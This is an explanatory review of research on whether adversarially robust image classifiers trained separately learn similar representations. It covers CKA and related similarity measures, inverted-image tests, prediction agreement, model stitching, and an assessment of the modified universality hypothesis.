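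## Do robust models trained separately learn the same representation?

Working out what a network has learned takes a lot of effort, and researchers usually study one network at a time. If all robust networks learned roughly the same representation, findings about one would also hold for the others. Olah and colleagues (2020) suggested that networks trained on the same task learn similar features, an idea they called universality. *If you’ve trained one you’ve trained them all* (Jones, Springer and colleagues, 2022) limited this claim to robust networks, and concluded that they tend towards one set of representations whatever their architecture, because robust training allows few others. *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity* (Jones, 2022) calls this the modified universality hypothesis.

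### Comparing two representations

Two networks can't be compared neuron by neuron, because the order of the neurons is arbitrary and their number may differ. Researchers instead give both networks the same N images and store the representations as the rows of two matrices, R and R′, with one column per neuron. They shift every column to a mean of zero and compute a similarity score, most often linear centred kernel alignment (CKA):

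$$\mathrm{CKA}(R,R') = \frac{\|R'^{\top}R\|_F^2}{\|R^{\top}R\|_F\,\|R'^{\top}R'\|_F}$$

Here ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA lies between 0 and 1, and rotating or rescaling a representation doesn't change it. If each network has only one neuron, CKA is the squared correlation between the two. Other measures pick up different kinds of similarity:

- Procrustes similarity rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the distance that remains.
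- Nearest-neighbour overlap lists the ten images closest to each image in each representation, then divides the number on both lists by the number on either. Two lists that share five images score 5/15, or 0.33.
- Representation topology divergence compares the shapes of the two clouds of points, such as how they form clusters. It has no fixed scale, so only its trend is informative.

### Why ordinary images can mislead

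Parts of an object tend to appear together, so two networks can respond to the same photographs for different reasons. Jones illustrates this with one neuron that detects cat ears and another that detects cat tails. Suppose one image in ten shows a cat, and the ears and tail are each visible in 90% of those images, independently. The two neurons then have a high CKA of 0.79.

Jones and colleagues used representation inversion to remove this overlap, starting each search from a seed image of a different class. If a network detects only tails, changing an image of a toucan to match the network's representation of a cat adds a tail but no ears. The other network's ear neuron then responds only to ears already in the seed image, and the CKA in the example falls to about 0.01.

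On ordinary ImageNet photographs, nine standard architectures had an average CKA of 0.67. On inverted images, their similarity was much lower. But as an architecture became more robust, its similarity to every other architecture rose, whether or not the other was robust.

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, independently developed a similar test. They inverted images through one network, then computed the CKA between a second network's representations of the original and inverted images. A score near 1 means the second network also represents the two sets almost identically. The table gives their results for ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10. Networks of the same kind differ only in their random starting weights. Paired figures are for the two directions of the test.

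| Inverted through | Tested on | Both networks, ordinary images | Original and inverted images | Worst-case inverted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Another standard | 0.967 | 0.605, 0.562 | 0.085, 0.064 |
| Robust | Another robust | 0.937 | 0.934, 0.939 | 0.096, 0.078 |
| Robust | Standard | 0.536 | 0.509 | 0.070 |
| Standard | Robust | 0.536 | 0.405 | 0.054 |

The two standard networks are nearly identical by the usual similarity measure, and slightly more alike than the two robust ones. But they are insensitive to different changes in the input. They gave the same label to only 52% or 35% of the inverted images, depending on the direction, while the two robust networks agreed on about 90%.

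The overlap between the robust and standard networks is asymmetric. The standard network agreed with the robust one on 55.5% of the images inverted through the robust network, but the robust network agreed on only 14.0% of those inverted through the standard one. Jones and colleagues also found an asymmetric overlap, which fits the idea that standard networks use many of the features robust networks use, plus others that robust networks don't use. Studying a robust network could therefore reveal some, but not all, of what a standard one has learned.

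For the last column, Nanda and colleagues searched for images that match the original in the first network and differ from it as much as possible in the second. Similarity almost disappears, even between two robust networks. The search gives these two goals equal weight, so some of the images may also match less well in the first network. Robust networks trained from different starting points usually ignore the same differences, but a search can still find differences that only one of them ignores.

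### Other measures and other datasets

Klabunde and colleagues asked whether the convergence depends on using CKA or ImageNet. They applied all four similarity measures to l2-trained networks, comparing each network only with others trained on the same dataset at the same radius. Most of their ImageNet networks came from Salman and colleagues. They report the similarity scores as plots, so the table gives the direction of each result and the range of clean accuracies.

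| | ImageNet | ImageNet-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architectures | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Radii | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 1 |
| Similarity on ordinary images | rises with ε | no consistent rise | no consistent rise |
| Similarity on inverted images | rises with ε | rises with ε | rises with ε |
| Clean accuracy at ε = 0 | 69.80–77.91% | 79.00–83.30% | 81.45–94.22% |
| Clean accuracy at largest ε | 53.11–69.67% | 66.46–76.26% | 57.48–86.14% |

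On ImageNet, the other measures generally agreed with CKA, so the rise in similarity there is not an artefact of how CKA is computed. On ordinary images from the other two datasets, only nearest-neighbour overlap had a statistically significant correlation with ε.

The ImageNet-100 result is weak evidence against convergence. Four architectures give only six pairs at each radius, and the networks were already so similar that there was little room for similarity to increase.

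The CIFAR-10 networks were not similar to begin with, but many of them were poorly trained. Klabunde and colleagues used almost the same training settings as for ImageNet. Without adversarial training, the two wide ResNet-50s reached only 83.31% and 82.52% accuracy, while the much smaller ResNet-18 reached 93.20%. At ε = 1, the best and worst networks were almost 29 percentage points apart. Networks of such different quality could have different representations regardless of the effect of robustness, so repeating the experiment with well-trained networks would be a fairer test.

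With inverted images, similarity rose with ε on all three datasets, which is the most consistent support for the hypothesis. However, Klabunde and colleagues describe changing each seed image in three steps, while the code that Jones published uses 2,000. If three is not a mistake, many of the inverted images may match their targets only roughly, and more closely for some networks than for others.

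*Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* reports that separately trained models also become more similar when they share more training data or more of the task. The networks in each of these comparisons shared both, so only the rise in similarity with ε, not its overall level, is evidence that robustness has an additional effect.

### Similar representations, different answers

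Robust networks trained separately are not fully interchangeable, because they can classify the same image differently. Klabunde and colleagues measured agreement, the share of images to which two networks assign the same class, and found that average agreement on ordinary images fell as ε grew. They also compared the full lists of class probabilities using Jensen–Shannon divergence, and found that pairs of networks varied more at larger radii. On inverted images, however, predictions became more similar as ε grew.

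Agreement falls partly because clean accuracy falls. Two networks always agree when both are right, and both are right less often at larger radii. If the ResNet-50 and the version twice as wide made independent errors, both would be right on 58% of images at ε = 0 and 42% at ε = 3.

Klabunde and colleagues checked whether differences in accuracy limited agreement. Two networks can agree on at most 100% of images minus the gap between their accuracies, so the limit for this pair is about 96% at ε = 3. Observed agreement was well below such limits, which shows that the networks' predictions are far from identical. However, agreement did rise relative to the range between the lowest and highest possible values, though they give this little weight because the lowest value assumes an unlikely pattern of errors. The fall in agreement therefore doesn't show that robust networks become less alike.

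For the ImageNet networks at ε = 3, the differences in representation were not confined to the images on which the predictions differed. CKA, Procrustes and the topological measure all gave slightly higher similarity for these images than for those on which the networks agreed. Nearest-neighbour overlap was lower, but by less than one neighbour out of ten.

A small difference in the final layer can change a network's prediction even when the representations are identical. Suppose two networks both represent an image with 1.0 unit of evidence for "dog" and 0.9 for "wolf". A final layer that weights both equally predicts "dog", while one that multiplies the wolf evidence by 1.2 gets 1.08 and predicts "wolf".

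To test this, Klabunde and colleagues replaced the final layers of the networks trained at ε = 3 with new ones, trained for 30 passes through ImageNet. The new classifiers agreed with each other more often than the original classifiers of either the robust or the standard networks, even though they were less accurate, which would normally lower agreement. The exceptions were pairs that included the ResNet-18, whose new classifier performed poorly.

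This is good evidence that much of the disagreement came from the final layers. Klabunde and colleagues suggest that representations become similar only late in training, when the original classifiers have too little time left to converge, but they did not track when this happens. Another possible reason is that the original classifiers learned from attacked images made separately for each network, whereas the new ones could all learn from the same ordinary images. Retraining the final layers of standard networks in the same way would show how much of the gain depends on robust representations.

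### Networks trained without labels

The networks so far all learned from labelled images, but contrastive learning can work without labels. It trains a network to give two altered copies of the same image similar representations, and to give different images different ones. A supervised version also trains the network to give images with the same label similar representations.

Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023), in *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*, trained ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 using contrastive methods and ordinary supervised learning. They used CKA to compare every layer of one network with every layer of another. After standard training, networks trained by different methods were similar only in their early layers. After adversarial training at an l∞ radius of 8/255, the later layers were also much more similar, and Ghofrani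 and colleagues concluded that the networks were converging on a universal set of representations.

This extends the hypothesis to differences in the training objective, but the test is less strict than one with inverted images. CKA can be high because different features occur together. The highlighted comparison also uses representations of attacked images. An attack can push the representations of standard networks in different directions, so part of the increase may reflect that robust networks are harder to disturb. Adversarial training also made the layers within each network more like one another, which could raise the similarity between layers of different networks without making their features match more precisely.

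### Joining two networks

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. It joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another with a linear connection and trains only that connection. If the combined network works well, the later layers can get the information they need from the early layers of the other network.

Balogh and Jelasity (2023), in *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations*, used a trained connection to join parts of two ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10. Both networks were trained for l∞ robustness, but by different research groups using different methods. When Balogh and Jelasity trained the connection adversarially, the combined network kept its clean and robust accuracy wherever they joined the two. Training the connection only on clean images destroyed the robustness if the join was in the first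 half of the network.

Balogh and Jelasity got nearly the same result when they cut a single robust network in two and rejoined its parts, so that loss does not mean the two representations are incompatible. Training only the connection, on clean inputs, was enough to reduce robustness and raise accuracy.

A robust and a standard network can be stitched together at any layer without losing clean accuracy, so clean accuracy is too easy a test to distinguish their representations. Robust accuracy is a stricter test, and it usually disappeared when one of the networks was standard, except when the robust network came first and the stitch was close to the output. Near the output, images of the same class form clusters that a linear map can easily match, and Balogh and Jelasity could even stitch together networks trained on different tasks there. Jones and colleagues had also used stitching, but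 only at the penultimate layer, where success is the weakest evidence of how the networks process an image.

### Which parts of the hypothesis hold

The best-supported part of the hypothesis is that robust networks depend on more similar features of the image than standard networks do. Jones et al., Nanda et al. and Klabunde et al. all found this with inverted images. Feather et al. found that metamers of robust networks are easier for other networks to recognise, which also supports it. Robust representations also seem similar enough for one network to use another's, at least on CIFAR-10.

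Robust networks make different predictions, and their similarity on ordinary images does not rise reliably outside ImageNet, so the stronger claim that training one is as good as training them all does not hold. The evidence is also too narrow to support a claim about every architecture, because Klabunde and colleagues tested only convolutional networks, and five of their seven ImageNet architectures are ResNets or close relatives.

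A finding about which visual features a robust network's representation responds to has a good chance of applying to another convolutional network trained on the same data at a similar radius. An explanation of why a network chose one label over another needs to be checked in each network, because the final layers can use the same features differently.
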